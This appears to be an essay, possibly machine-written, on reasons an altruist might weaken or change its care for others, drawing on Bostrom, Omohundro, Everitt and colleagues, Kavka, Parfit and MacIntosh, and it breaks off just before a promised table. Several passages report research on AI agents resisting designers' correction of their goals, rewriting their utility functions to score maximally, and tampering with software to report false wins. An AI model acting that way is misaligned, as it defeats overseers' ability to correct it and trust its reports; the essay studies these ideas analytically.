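# Reasons an altruist might have to weaken or change its own care for others

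## What it means to care about others and to change that care

An altruist is an agent that wants others to fare well for their own sake, not as a means to something else. If it comes to care less, it will probably help less, which is worse for the people it cares about now. But moral philosophers, game theorists and psychologists have all described cases in which an altruist might do more for others by caring less or by caring in a different way. A negotiator who cannot stand to disappoint the people across the table gives away what her own side needed. A hospice nurse who grieves over each patient as she would over a relative may leave the job within a couple of years, and then she can no longer help the patients there.

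Whether an altruist should ever deliberately weaken or change its care for others is a separate question from whether it would still care afterwards. Both answers depend on what changes, because the word "care" covers several things that can change separately.

### Concern and its workings

Suppose a retired man drives his neighbour to the hospital for dialysis three times a week. He is an altruist towards her if he would want her to do well even after she had moved away, when he could expect neither thanks nor company. If he drives her because he hopes to inherit her house, he is not an altruist towards her, even though his behaviour looks the same.

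His terminal concern is her welfare, which he values for its own sake. "Terminal" and "final" both describe a goal that an agent has for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one it has because of what the goal leads to. His concern for her welfare shows in that he would be delighted if a kidney transplant ended the drives altogether.

The implementation of his care is the set of feelings, habits and decision rules through which his concern for her leads to action. He feels a pang when he sees her climb the stairs slowly, he keeps certain mornings free, and he cancels only if he is ill himself. These are distinct from the concern itself, and he could stop feeling the pang but still keep those mornings free.

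A self-edit is a change that an agent deliberately makes to its own values, feelings or dispositions. The man makes one if he notices that he lies awake over her blood results, decides that this does her no good, and trains himself to stop. He does not make one if he grows bored with her, because he didn't choose to. He also does not make one if he learns of a better clinic and starts driving her there, because he has only found a better way to get what he already wanted.

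*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), a philosophical paper mainly about the motives of advanced artificial agents, gives a familiar human example of deliberately changing one's final goals. Somebody who decides to have a child may foresee that they will come to value the child for its own sake, although they do not particularly value it yet and may not even like children.

### A number for care

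Game theorists often represent concern for another person as a weight. The agent acts as if it were trying to make this sum as large as possible:

own payoff + *a* × the other's payoff

The number *a* is the care weight. Suppose that the agent can keep 10 units for itself, or accept 6 so that the other person gets 8:

- With *a* = 0.75, keeping is worth 10 and sharing is worth 6 + 0.75 × 8 = 12, so the agent shares.
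- With *a* = 0.25, keeping is still worth 10 and sharing is worth 6 + 0.25 × 8 = 8, so the agent keeps.

The switch comes at *a* = 0.5. A weight of 0 is self-interest, a weight of 1 counts the other person's payoff as much as one's own, and a negative weight is spite. *Comparative Statics of Altruism and Spite* defines this weight as the marginal effect of another person's material payoff on one's utility, divided by the marginal effect of one's own payoff. In that paper, the straight-line formula is an approximation that holds in the limit of weak altruism or spite, and the weight can also apply to a social payoff such as the level of a public good. Philip Kitcher's *Varieties of Altruism* presents a related idea in philosophy, where concern for others can be expressed formally as the difference between what an agent wants when it considers only itself and what it wants once it takes account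 of someone else's wishes.

When there are several other people, the formula has a separate weight for each, so an agent can shrink all the weights a little or set some to zero.

A serious limitation of the care weight is that an observer has to estimate it from behaviour, which depends on both terminal concern and implementation. The man who hopes for the house acts as if his care weight were high for as long as the hope lasts, while a devoted man who has not slept for a week may act as if his were low. So an observer who sees the measured weight fall can't tell without further tests whether the person cares less or is just worse at acting on that care.

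### When an agent has reason to change its own goals

An agent is more likely to get what it now wants if it keeps wanting it, so nearly any final goal gives the agent a reason to protect that goal from change. Bostrom calls this tendency "goal-content integrity"; a plainer name is goal preservation.

The argument covers only final goals. As Bostrom points out, an intelligent agent will routinely revise its subgoals as it learns. Even for final goals, the rule has exceptions that its own proponents acknowledge. Omohundro (2009) names three in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture on the drives of artificial systems, and Bostrom names four. Both refer to an agent's utility function, a rule that assigns every outcome a number according to how desirable the agent finds it. Omohundro attributes all the exceptions to the fact that the utility function physically exists in the world,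 so it takes up room, other agents may be able to look at it, and the agent's goals can be about it.

Both lists include goals about one's own goals. Omohundro's deliberately odd example is a system that wants to maximise the time during which its stored utility function has the value zero, and the best thing such a system can do is rewrite itself. Bostrom's more human example is an agent whose final goal is to become the type of agent that is motivated by values such as compassion. An altruist who wants only for others to fare well has no goal of this kind, so the exception gives it no reason to change. An altruist who also wants to be fair-minded might deliberately weaken a fierce attachment to family. A goal of this kind could equally lead an altruist to care more.

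The burden of storage is on both lists too. If part of a utility function takes a lot of memory or computation, and the agent will hardly ever need it, the agent may do better to delete it. For an altruist, this would mean dropping its concern for beings whose lives it will almost certainly never affect. Omohundro thinks such cases are unlikely. People are presumably limited more by attention than by memory, and they could not consider every stranger's welfare before each purchase.

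The exception that matters most for altruists, which Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman, arises in conflict. An agent may add to its utility function a preference for retribution against anyone who has harmed it, even when retaliating leaves it worse off, and then reveal the change. A would-be attacker who believes the agent has reason to stay away. An altruist could do the same to protect others. Out of concern for them, it would then have come to want the suffering of anyone who harmed them as an end in itself.

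Bostrom gives social signalling as one reason an agent might change its final goals. Other agents may perceive its goals and use them to judge whether to deal with it. To win their trust, the agent might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal and let them verify that it has done so. Altruists have a particular difficulty winning trust, because someone who cares about everyone's welfare may break a promise to one partner whenever doing so would help others more. A partner who knows this has reason to be cautious. Making promise-keeping an end in itself removes the worry, but the altruist will then sometimes keep a promise when breaking it would do more good.

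Bostrom's remaining exception, social preferences, has no counterpart in Omohundro's talk. Other agents may have preferences about an agent's goals, and it may change its goals to satisfy or frustrate those preferences. Such preferences matter to a selfish agent only when the others can reward or punish it, but they matter to an altruist directly. For example, if a wife wants her husband to care more about her than about strangers, his concern for her already gives him a reason to become a little less impartial.

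*Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) adds cases in which a system changes its goals under duress. A system that has become very poor might accept payment to change its goals so that it promotes a marketer's products. A defeated military system will prefer a change that preserves some of its original goals to being completely destroyed. An altruist in that position gives up part of its concern for others to save the rest, because it can still help people if it survives with less concern.

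All of these cases invite the objection that the agent could keep its goals and just behave as the rewritten agent would. Bostrom makes this point himself about one special case. Some agents treat their own choices as evidence of how similar agents elsewhere will choose, and such an agent might adopt an altruistic goal towards those others to gain evidence that they will do likewise. Bostrom observes that it could get an equivalent outcome by choosing at each moment as if it had that goal. The reply has to be that having the goal sometimes makes a difference in itself, most clearly when somebody else can see that the agent has it.

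### Three conditions

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, turn this reply into conditions. Their subject is a hypothetical artificial general intelligence, and they expect three conditions to account for most cases in which it would want to change its utility function:

1. It expects to do better, as measured by its old utility function, if it makes the change.
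2. It cares about how other agents will interact with it.
3. Others can observe its utility function at least in part.

A small game shows why all three matter. Alice moves first and plays either Nice or Mean. The agent promises her a reward for Nice, but once she has played it, the agent would lose something and gain nothing by rewarding her. Alice therefore expects no reward and plays Mean. If the agent visibly changes its goals so that breaking its word counts as a heavy loss, Alice can rely on the promise and plays Nice. The agent ends up better off by its original standard, but only because Alice could see the change.

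The first condition matters most, because Miller and colleagues hold that a rational agent should change its goals if and only if the change makes it better off by its *current* goals. An altruist's current goals are largely about other people's welfare, which rules out some tempting changes. For example, a pill that left the man content whatever happened to his neighbour would make him happier but would not help her, so his concern for her gives him no reason to take it.

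Conditions two and three apply only to an agent whose trouble lies with other agents. Miller and colleagues conclude that a system that quickly became the most powerful being in the universe would probably leave its goals alone, because it would have nobody to impress. A human altruist with nobody to impress could still wear out. The hospice nurse benefits from being calmer even if no patient or colleague ever notices. Of the listed exceptions, Bostrom's storage costs come closest to her case, but the fit is poor because he has in mind parts of a utility function that an agent rarely uses, whereas her grief exhausts her because she feels it every day. The theory was developed for agents that can read and rewrite their own goals at will, and it barely covers creatures that tire.

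### Five self-edits and four reasons for them

An altruist can change how it cares in at least five ways, and an argument for one is often a poor argument for another. The table illustrates each with a change that the man with the car might make.

| Self-edit | What the man would do | Reasons that chiefly recommend it |
|---|---|---|
| Lowering the care weight | Let his neighbour's welfare count for less against his own time | Bargaining, endurance |
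| Narrowing whom one cares about | Go on caring about her and stop caring about the other patients he used to drive | Signalling, endurance |
| Adding a rival goal | Come to want revenge on anyone who cheats her, whatever it costs him | Bargaining, signalling |
| Turning down feeling | Stop suffering whenever she suffers | Effectiveness, endurance |
| Adopting a new decision rule | Drive whoever has the most urgent appointment, not whoever pleads hardest | Effectiveness, bargaining |

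The care weight *a* helps to distinguish these changes. Lowering care reduces *a* for everyone. Narrowing it sets *a* to zero for some people and leaves it unchanged for the rest. A rival goal leaves every *a* unchanged but adds a new term to the sum, which can outweigh the old ones. Turning down feeling and adopting a new rule are changes to implementation, so they should not change the formula if they work as intended. Whether they do, or whether a person who stops feeling eventually stops caring, is a factual question.

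The four reasons are bargaining, signalling, effectiveness and endurance. Bargaining concerns the terms on which an altruist helps. If a man will always pay his brother's debts in the end, and his brother knows it, he cannot credibly threaten to stop. Caring less might get the brother to look for work. Signalling concerns trust, and what friends, allies and trading partners conclude from the values they believe an agent has. Effectiveness concerns the quality of the help, for instance whether strong feeling directs it to the most visible person rather than the one in greatest need. Endurance concerns how long the help continues.

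There are five views on whether an altruist should change its care for others. The most conservative is that it should leave its care as it is, because a future self that cares less will do less of what the present self wants done. The most permissive is that it should change itself whenever doing so does more good, even if it becomes a worse person. A third view allows changes to feelings, habits and rules as long as the altruist's concern for others as an end in itself stays fixed. A fourth holds that an agent willing to give up its concern for a good enough result never had real care in the first place. The fifth, more practical view is that changing one's care is unnecessary, because an agent can secure the same bargains and trust through promises, contracts and other commitments while caring as much as before.

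## The view that an altruist should leave its care as it is

The argument for this view is that an agent has to judge any change to its values by the values it has now. If an altruist will care less about others after the change, it will help them less. So by its present values the change looks bad, unless it also benefits others enough to make up for the lost help.

Suppose the earlier choice, between keeping 10 units and accepting 6 so that another person gets 8, comes up every week. An agent with a care weight of 0.75 shares, an outcome it values at 12. If it lowers its weight to 0.25, its future self will keep the 10 units, an outcome the present agent values at only 10. The future self will be satisfied with that choice, but this gives the present agent no reason to lower its weight.

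The loss is 2 units a week. If the agent counts each week at 90% of the week before, the total loss is 2 / (1 − 0.9) = 20. Lowering the weight would still be worthwhile if it brought about something else that the agent now values at more than 20, and whether it would do so depends on the case.

### Gandhi and the pill

The usual illustration is a thought experiment in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he does not want people to die and can foresee that he would kill if he took it. He would be content as a murderer, but that makes no difference to him.

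The example is convincing partly because it is an easy case. The pill would turn Gandhi's concern for others into its opposite and do nobody any good. A milder pill, or a series of small ones, would be harder to judge. Gandhi also has other reasons to refuse, since he believes that killing is wrong and would presumably hate to become a killer. We would therefore expect him to refuse even if the three-step argument were bad.

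To separate these reasons, suppose Gandhi will spend the rest of his life alone on an island where he can neither help nor harm anyone. Nobody will be worse off if he takes the pill, so the three-step argument gives him no reason to refuse. If he would still refuse, it must be because he values being a person who cares, which the argument does not cover.

According to the three-step argument, an altruist's care is worth keeping because of the help it leads to. Bostrom similarly suggests that for software agents that can copy themselves or switch bodies, keeping their final goals may be more fundamental than surviving as a particular object, since a copy with the same goals can carry on the work. If the retired man who drives his neighbour to dialysis had an equally devoted niece who was ready to take over every drive, he could lose his own concern without his neighbour missing an appointment.

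The argument is therefore strongest against lowering the care weight and against narrowing whom one cares about, because both lead fairly directly to less help. Coming to want revenge as an end in itself is also a bad change by this standard, unless it deters enough harm, because the altruist will spend time and money on punishment that could have gone to helping. The argument gives much less reason to leave feelings unchanged, because the man who trains himself to stop lying awake over his neighbour's blood results may still drive her as often as before.

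### Which agents keep their goals

Omohundro and Bostrom made the argument informally. Everitt, Filan and colleagues formalized it in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and found that it holds for only one of the three kinds of agent they compared.

In their model, the agent repeatedly acts and receives an observation from the world. Each action combines something the agent does in the world with a choice of the utility function it will have at the next step. In a second version, the agent instead chooses its next policy, the rule by which it picks actions. The utility function gives each step a score between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these scores, multiplying each by a discount factor γ for every step of delay, so that later scores count for less. The agent can rewrite itself completely at any moment, so whether it keeps its goals depends on whether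 it wants to.

The three kinds of agent evaluate a possible self-edit differently:

- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present utility function, but it predicts its own future actions as if the edit would not affect them.
- A *realistic* agent also uses its present utility function, and it correctly predicts that its future self will act on whatever values the edit leaves it with.

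The table shows how much this matters in the weekly choice about the 10 units. For each of three possible edits, it gives the value that each kind of agent would expect from one week with that edit in place. The contentment pill makes the agent rate every outcome at 20. The agent then does not mind what happens, so we can suppose that it keeps the 10 units.

| Kind of agent | Leave the weight at 0.75 | Lower the weight to 0.25 | Take the contentment pill |
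|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 12 | 10 | 20 |
| Ignorant | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Realistic | 12 | 10 | 10 |

The hedonistic agent takes the pill. Everitt and colleagues prove that it can do no better than to adopt a utility function that gives every situation the top score of 1, which yields the highest possible total, 1 / (1 − γ). In their example, a chess-playing program finds a bug in its text interface that lets it enter a command instead of a move, and the command makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens. The program then has no reason to win at chess, although it may still try to stop anyone from changing the function back.

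The ignorant agent expects to share in every case, so it is indifferent between the three edits and may damage its own values by accident. The realistic agent leaves its weight alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts out choosing the best actions by its original utility function, every later version of it will continue to do so. It may still alter itself in harmless ways, for example to compute faster. Hibbard (2012) had proved only that at least one best policy leaves the agent unmodified, which is also true of ignorant agents.

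Everitt and colleagues themselves call it "nearly tautological" that realistic agents perform well by their original utility function, since they define a realistic agent as one that tries to do so. The theorem is still useful because it makes clear what an agent must do to protect its goals. It must foresee how a self-edit will change its behaviour and judge the result by its current goals, and intelligence alone guarantees neither.

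The theorem also depends on assumptions, the most important of which for altruists is that what the agent observes depends on its actions and not on how it has modified itself. This rules out most of the exceptions that Omohundro and Bostrom list, including every case in which a partner or an enemy sees the agent's values and treats it differently because of them. It also leaves out exhaustion, since an agent in the model can have any utility function without getting tired. So the theorem's conclusion, that an agent should leave its values as they are, applies to a negotiator or a nurse only if changing her care would affect nothing except her own later choices.

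The theorem is also limited to the actions the agent actually takes. A later version of the agent could behave badly in situations that it would reach only by acting differently. By this standard, if a man is certain he will never drink, it would be harmless for him to become someone who would abandon his neighbour when drunk. That is true for a perfectly reliable agent, but people sometimes do things they were certain they would never do.

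A realistic agent also protects its goals when they are mistaken. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent would resist if its designers wanted to correct a wrongly specified utility function. If the designers had built it to learn its values gradually by changing its utility function, it would want to turn itself into an agent that no longer learned. An altruist could go wrong in the same way. Someone who thinks a good life is simply a long one might protect that conviction against the objections of a patient who would rather have fewer treatments and more time at home.

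This danger is much smaller if the altruist's terminal concern is for the patient's welfare, whatever that turns out to be. When the patient explains what she wants, the altruist learns about her welfare, and the concern itself does not change. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, and suggests this may be because they do not know precisely what those goals are. If he is right, people who seem to be changing their values may sometimes only be finding out what they already valued, and an altruist has no reason to prevent that.

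### The timing objection

Everitt and colleagues show what an agent will do if it judges the future by its present goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that an agent that abandons a goal is not irrational in the way the goal-preservation argument requires.

They distinguish two kinds of rationality. Means-rationality is adopting suitable means to one's ends, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) calls instrumental rationality. Ends-rationality is choosing one's ends for good reasons. Bostrom discusses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit that shows how someone can have the first without the second. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the normal way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would accept agony on a Tuesday to avoid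 a mild pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this preference is irrational, but the man may still be excellent at planning his life around it.

The goal-preservation argument is supposed to work for almost any final goal, including a pointless or wicked one, so it cannot depend on the goal being good to have. Southan and colleagues conclude that its proponents can appeal only to means-rationality, which forbids having an end while failing to take the means one believes it requires. An agent can meet that requirement either by taking the means or by giving up the end.

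Suppose the man stops caring about his neighbour on Monday and doesn't give her a lift to hospital on Wednesday. By Wednesday, getting her to hospital is no longer one of his ends, so he isn't failing to take the means to any end he has. If he was irrational at all, it must have been when he stopped caring on Monday.

Critics of the timing argument say that the man made a mistake when he dropped his concern on Monday. That day he still wanted her to get to the hospital on Wednesday, and he knew that she would not get there unless he went on wanting it. If he had sold his car instead, everyone would agree that he had thrown away a means he needed, and his concern was just as necessary as the car. Defenders reply that a goal is a special kind of means. Selling the car would leave him with a goal he cannot achieve. If he drops his concern, however, the drive is no longer his goal by the time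 it fails to happen, so he never has a goal that he has failed to achieve.

The critics have the stronger argument. Someone is irrational about means when they fail to take a step they know their goal requires, whether or not they will still have that goal when the consequences arrive. Otherwise, a man who wanted to drive his neighbour to hospital could plan to miss the trip, arrange to forget about the neighbour before then, and still count as perfectly rational about means.

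Even if the timing objection succeeds, it is only a claim about what rationality requires, and an agent can have a strong reason to do something that rationality does not require. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, reports that almost everyone accepts that an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. Sharadin argues that the leading accounts of "promotes" do not support Bostrom's warnings about agents that seek extreme amounts of resources, but the man's case is straightforward. His neighbour is more likely to get to hospital if he goes on caring about her, so on Monday he has a reason to go on caring.

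How much the objection matters therefore depends on what the agent wants. Some people want to have goals and meet them, as a keen maker of to-do lists might. For them, dropping a goal before they miss it is not a failure, and they could improve their record by adopting easier goals, much as the hedonistic agent does. Other goals last only as long as the interest behind them. A man who collects stamps because he enjoys it can stop when he gets bored without failing anyone.

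An altruist's concern is different because it is about somebody else. The neighbour will need dialysis on Wednesday whether or not the man still cares, and on Monday he cares about that need, not about avoiding unmet goals of his own. So the timing objection does little to weaken the view that he should keep his concern. At most it shows that if he dropped it, he would be at fault for letting her down but not for a mistake in reasoning.

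### Who judges the change

So far the altruist has been able to predict what a change would do. People are much worse at this than Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent. They do not know exactly what their concern consists of and can only guess how they would behave with less of it, which makes them somewhat like the ignorant agent. This uncertainty is a reason to be careful with any change that would be hard to undo.

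People also have mixed motives. Suppose the man is tired and considers caring a little less about his neighbour, so that he would be comfortable driving her twice a week instead of three times. A volunteer would cover the third trip whenever one was free. He tells himself that this is for her benefit, because he would keep driving her for longer. If he would otherwise give up after 40 weeks, he would drive her 120 times. At two drives a week, he would have to continue for more than 60 weeks to exceed that total.

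Suppose a fair estimate is 50 weeks, which gives her 100 drives and makes the change bad for her. If he guesses 65 weeks, he gets 130 drives and the change looks good for her. His guess is only 30% too high, it is about something he has never tried, and believing it gets him a free day every week. He can fairly count the free day as a benefit to himself, since even a devoted altruist's own payoff is part of the sum. But he may count it twice if he also lets it raise his estimate of how well she will do.

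He is also unlikely to discover the error later. He will never find out how long he would have lasted at three drives a week, and when he looks back on the decision, he will care less about her missed trips than he does now. If he is pleased with the arrangement then, it may be only because the change weakened the concern by which he judges it. The hedonistic agent evaluates its edits in the same way. He should therefore decide before the change what would count as failure, such as her missing two appointments in a month. It would be better still to ask her, or a friend who gains nothing from the free day.

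He can also ask himself whether he would still want the change without the part that benefits him. If the trouble is that he lies awake worrying, he could try to worry less and keep all three drives. If that doesn't appeal to him, he probably wanted the change for the free day.

But refusing to change his values does not protect him from this kind of bias. Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem rules out the realistic chess program rewriting its goal, but not tampering with the chessboard software to make it report wins that never happened. The man can do something similar without weakening his concern. On busy days, he can avoid asking how his neighbour gets home so that he doesn't find out if she is stranded at the hospital, even though he would still drop everything if he knew.

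Bias can also favour leaving things as they are. If the man is proud of never having missed a drive, he will be quick to find reasons why no change could help his neighbour, though she might prefer a less devoted driver who had slept. The suspicion of self-interest applies to whichever option the altruist would find more comfortable, and for a man who enjoys being indispensable, that may well be changing nothing. It therefore does not support a general rule against changing how one cares.

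## The view that an altruist should change itself whenever that does more good

Supporters of this view also judge a change by the concern an altruist has now. If the man's neighbour would somehow do better with a driver who cared less, his concern for her is a reason to care less. If he refuses to change, he puts his own good character ahead of her health.

An altruist can get what it wants by ceasing to want it. In *Retaliation Rationalized*, MacIntosh (1991) imagines a donor who will hand over a gift only if the recipient stops wanting it. Someone who wants to enjoy the gift gains nothing by changing, because he will not enjoy what he no longer wants. But people also want things for reasons other than their own enjoyment. A man who makes a will wants his family to have his money after he is dead and wants nothing. An altruist's concern for a sick neighbour is similar, since her recovery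 is just as good for her if the altruist has stopped caring by the time it happens.

Omohundro and Bostrom list exceptions to goal preservation, which are cases where an agent would change its own goals. The permissive view goes further, holding that an altruist *ought* to change itself whenever that does more good, even if it becomes a worse person and later does wrong.

### A threat that a good person cannot sincerely make

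In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) describes a nation that believes only the threat of nuclear retaliation will stop a rival from attacking it. The nation expects leaks or spies to expose a bluff, so it must really intend to retaliate. It also knows that retaliation would be wrong. Striking back would punish the leaders who ordered the attack, but it would kill many millions of innocent people and might add enough fallout to wipe out humanity.

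Kavka calls this a special deterrent situation. A defender is in one if it believes, reasonably and correctly, that four conditions hold:

1. To prevent an extremely harmful and unjust offence, it will probably have to intend to harm innocent people if the offence occurs.
2. That intention would very likely deter the offender.
3. Both harms would be very large, and retaliation would do roughly as much harm as the offence, or less.
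4. If the offence occurred anyway, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

Kavka adds a moral premise that when an enormous amount is at stake, people should do whatever has the highest expected utility. Expected utility is the balance of good over bad, with each possible result weighted by its probability. He restricts the premise so that even people who think some acts are always wrong, such as deliberately killing the innocent, can accept it. It applies only when the aim is to prevent great harm, people will otherwise suffer serious injustice, and the act brings at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil.

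Three paradoxes follow. The first is that it can be right to intend to do something that it would be wrong to do. This contradicts a principle that Kavka finds, at least implicitly, in Aquinas, Bentham and Kant, and that the philosopher Anthony Kenny used to condemn nuclear deterrence. The principle is plausible because an intention normally matters only through the act it leads to. A man who plans to murder his neighbour, and fails only because the neighbour has a heart attack first, is as bad as a murderer. But the nation's intention to retaliate can itself stop the rival from attacking, and if it does, the nation never has occasion to act on it. The nation wants to have this intention and accepts a small risk of acting on it, but it doesn't have to want to retaliate.

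The second paradox is that a rational and good defender cannot form this intention, although it ought to. Kavka calls such a defender "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". A defender disposed to retaliate either does not treat the conclusive moral reasons against retaliation as decisive, and so is not good, or treats them as decisive but is disposed to act against them, and so is not rational. The good defender can swear to retaliate, but that is only trying to form the intention. A vengeful defender, who wants to punish the offender however much this harms others, can form it.

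The third paradox is that it can be right for a good person to try to corrupt himself. He ought to have the intention but cannot have it while he is both rational and good, so he ought to become someone who cares more about retribution than about the vital interests of innocent people. Among the self-edits listed earlier, this one adds a rival goal strong enough to outweigh his concern for others.

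He cannot do this just by deciding to. Kavka suggests that he would have to start some process, such as a programme of re-education, and hope that it changed him, much as a lazy but ambitious student might enrol at a good college hoping to pick up his classmates' habits. Strategists already knew that a defender can make a threat more credible by handing control of the retaliation to a machine or to somebody with a strong desire to punish. Kavka adds that the defender's own future self can serve the same purpose. The defender turns himself into a person who will do what he would now refuse to do. He therefore risks killing on purpose, whereas a driver who speeds to hospital with a sick passenger risks killing someone by accident.

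One objection is that a good person who tries to become corrupt will probably fail, so he would do better to bluff. Kavka has three replies. In some situations, self-corruption might be more likely to work than a bluff. The defender can also bluff while he tries to change, and keep bluffing if he fails. And the objection does not apply to a defender who is already corrupt enough to retaliate.

Kavka rejects Thomas Nagel's claim that the idea of justifiably sacrificing one's integrity is incoherent, and he thinks the rule against wrongful intentions probably needs an exception. But he finds it hard to accept that morality could require people to make themselves worse, and he admits that he sees no entirely satisfactory solution.

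### Motives that lead good people to act wrongly

Kavka's argument depends on a catastrophe, but Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, uses consequentialism to reach a similar conclusion about ordinary life. Consequentialism is the theory that the one ultimate moral aim is for outcomes to be as good as possible. Parfit is not convinced that it is the best moral theory, but he defends it against the charge that it undermines itself.

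Parfit calls people pure do-gooders if they are always disposed to do whatever would make the outcome best. The charge is that a world full of them would probably be worse than a world of people with other motives. Most happiness comes from acting on strong desires, such as love for particular people or the wish to work well, and pure do-gooders would seldom act on these. Self-deception could also lead them to do harm. Someone who wants another person dead can easily believe that the death would be for the best, so it is safer for people to be strongly disposed not to kill, even when they think that killing would help.

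Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating if things go worse, by the theory's own standard, when everybody tries to follow it. He denies that this makes the theory a failure. Consequentialists judge motives by their effects, just as they judge acts, so if a world of pure do-gooders would be worse, their own theory implies that people ought to acquire other motives.

People with those better motives will sometimes do what they believe is wrong. In Parfit's example, Clare can either benefit her child or give much greater benefits to a stranger, and she helps her child because she loves him. Suppose the child would gain 10 and the stranger 30. If Clare gave both a care weight of 1, she would help the stranger. If she gives her child a weight of 4 instead, his gain counts for 40 against the stranger's 30, so she helps him, and the outcome is worse by 20. But if her love makes the two of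 them better off by more than 20 between one such choice and the next, it would be wrong for her to get rid of it.

Parfit calls Clare's choice blameless wrongdoing. She acts wrongly by consequentialist standards, and she could have acted differently if her motives had been different. But she acts from a love that she ought to keep, so she does not deserve blame and should not feel remorse. It follows that someone with the best motives cannot always avoid acting wrongly. Parfit thinks this is tolerable because such a person can still avoid doing anything blameworthy.

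Clare would do even better if she could love her child and switch the love off whenever other people needed her more. Parfit replies that love can't be switched off this way. He imagines a harder case in which Clare saves her child's life and several strangers die as a result. Perhaps it would have been better overall if she had never loved him. But she had no reason to expect this, and if she had tried to lose her love when she learned of the danger, the strangers would have died before she succeeded.

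Parfit uses a case of blackmail to answer the objection that, if Clare ought to have a motive, acting on it cannot be wrong. A man with a public career once exposed a criminal, who now threatens to kill the man's children unless he appears in an obscene film. The man knows that the criminal will later use the film to make him help with minor crimes, and that he will give in to save his career. Parfit thinks the man should agree to the film, and that most opponents of consequentialism would say the same. Yet the man acts wrongly when he later helps with the crimes, because he is protecting only his career. Parfit then adds a condition to the case: the criminal will kill the children if the man gives up his career to escape the blackmail. The man therefore ought to keep his disposition to give in, even though it is wrong to act on it.

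The blackmailed man cares about other people as much as before, but he has put himself in a position where he will not always act on that care, so his case does not show that an altruist may stop caring. Clare's case is closer to a change in care, because she loves her child and so gives the stranger's welfare less weight relative to her child's.

Parfit's argument may also require an altruist to care less about the people closest to it. It would be bad if everyone were a pure do-gooder, but very few people are, and one more might do a great deal of good. Parfit observed in January 1983 that he might make the outcome better by avoiding close personal ties and letting his other strong desires weaken. By the same reasoning, the man with the car might have to care less about his neighbour to help strangers who need him more, so the permissive view does not generally allow him to relax.

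Parfit also considers whether people might do more good if they stopped believing in consequentialism. He thinks it would be dangerous if everyone did. If circumstances changed and their new beliefs began to lead to disaster, nobody would remember why they had adopted them or see a reason to revise them. At least a few people should therefore keep believing in consequentialism and keep the evidence of what happened. An altruist who plans to care less could take a similar precaution by telling a friend the reason for the change and what would make it a mistake.

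### Whether the later act becomes rational

Kavka and Parfit agree that a change can be right even when the acts it leads to are wrong. In *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, MacIntosh (1992) makes a stronger claim about rationality, that the change can make the later act rational too. He developed it as an alternative to David Gauthier's view that carrying out a threat can be rational because adopting the intention was rational.

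MacIntosh starts from the standard theory that a rational choice is the one that best serves the preferences the agent has when it chooses. He applies this to choosing preferences as well as acts. At first the defender wants as little harm as possible. It can best achieve this by coming to prefer retaliating if attacked, so it should change its preferences. If the rival attacks anyway, the defender now prefers to retaliate, and the standard theory implies that it should.

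MacIntosh argues that the defender has no reason to drop its new preference once deterrence has failed, even though it acquired that preference to prevent harm. The reason for acquiring a preference is different from what the preference is for. A man might take up chess only to please a friend, come to love the game, and keep playing after the friendship ends. Similarly, the defender comes to want retaliation as an end in itself. After an attack, it no longer has its old preference for minimising harm in every situation, which would have been a reason to change back.

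MacIntosh would keep the change as small as possible. The defender should still hate harm, except in retaliation against attackers whom its readiness to retaliate could have deterred. If it learns that nothing could have deterred an attack, it will not want to retaliate. In *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality* (2013), MacIntosh extends the argument to promises. If people can cooperate only by trusting each other to keep agreements that each would gain by breaking, they should come to care more about keeping promises than about their original goals.

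MacIntosh and Kavka disagree about how the change can happen. Kavka thinks a rational defender would have to arrange for something to alter its values. MacIntosh thinks an ideally rational agent would acquire the new preference as soon as it saw the advantage, much as it would acquire a new belief on seeing the evidence. He allows that humans may be psychologically unable to do this, in which case they would have to condition themselves and take the downsides of doing so into account. The dispute therefore matters little for human altruists, most of whom, like Clare, cannot change their deepest motives at will.

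They also disagree about whether the changed defender is corrupt. According to MacIntosh, it can seem corrupt only by the standard of its old preferences, and those preferences gave it reason to change.

Parfit gives an example that tests this. A man on a desert island is enslaved by someone who threatens to blow them both up whenever he disobeys. The man frees himself by visibly becoming someone who ignores threats, and he makes himself believe that ignoring them is always rational. His former master forgets the change and demands a coconut under the same threat. The man refuses, knowing that the master will set off the bomb. Parfit says it was rational to acquire the disposition and the belief, but the refusal is still irrational because it is disastrous for the man and does nobody any good.

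MacIntosh can agree that the man's belief is false, because he thinks beliefs should follow the evidence and not convenience. But if the man had instead changed what he wanted, so that he would rather die than obey, MacIntosh would have to call the refusal rational. Parfit can disagree because he thinks some preferences are irrational in themselves, such as indifference to agony on future Tuesdays.

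For an altruist, it matters more whether the later act is right than whether it is rational. If Gandhi had taken the pill, his murders would have served his new preferences, but his victims would still have died. Kavka is right that retaliation would still be wrong even if the defender had come to prefer it. The main reason not to retaliate is that millions of innocent people would die, and the defender's new preference makes them no better off. For the same reason, it is hard to accept MacIntosh's suggestion that a defender who starts with good values and reasons correctly from them arguably remains moral, even if it ends up retaliating.

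MacIntosh's argument does help explain why the threat would work. If the defender had only an irrational urge to retaliate, the rival could hope that the defender would become rational after an attack and hold back, but it could not hope for this if the defender calmly preferred retaliation.

### When changing oneself is better than bluffing

The deterrence argument works only if a real change achieves something that pretending would not. MacIntosh gives figures for part of this comparison. An attack does 50 units of harm, and retaliation does another 50. A defender that does not intend to retaliate will be attacked, while one that really prefers retaliation has only a 1% chance of being attacked. The table adds two bluffs with made-up probabilities.

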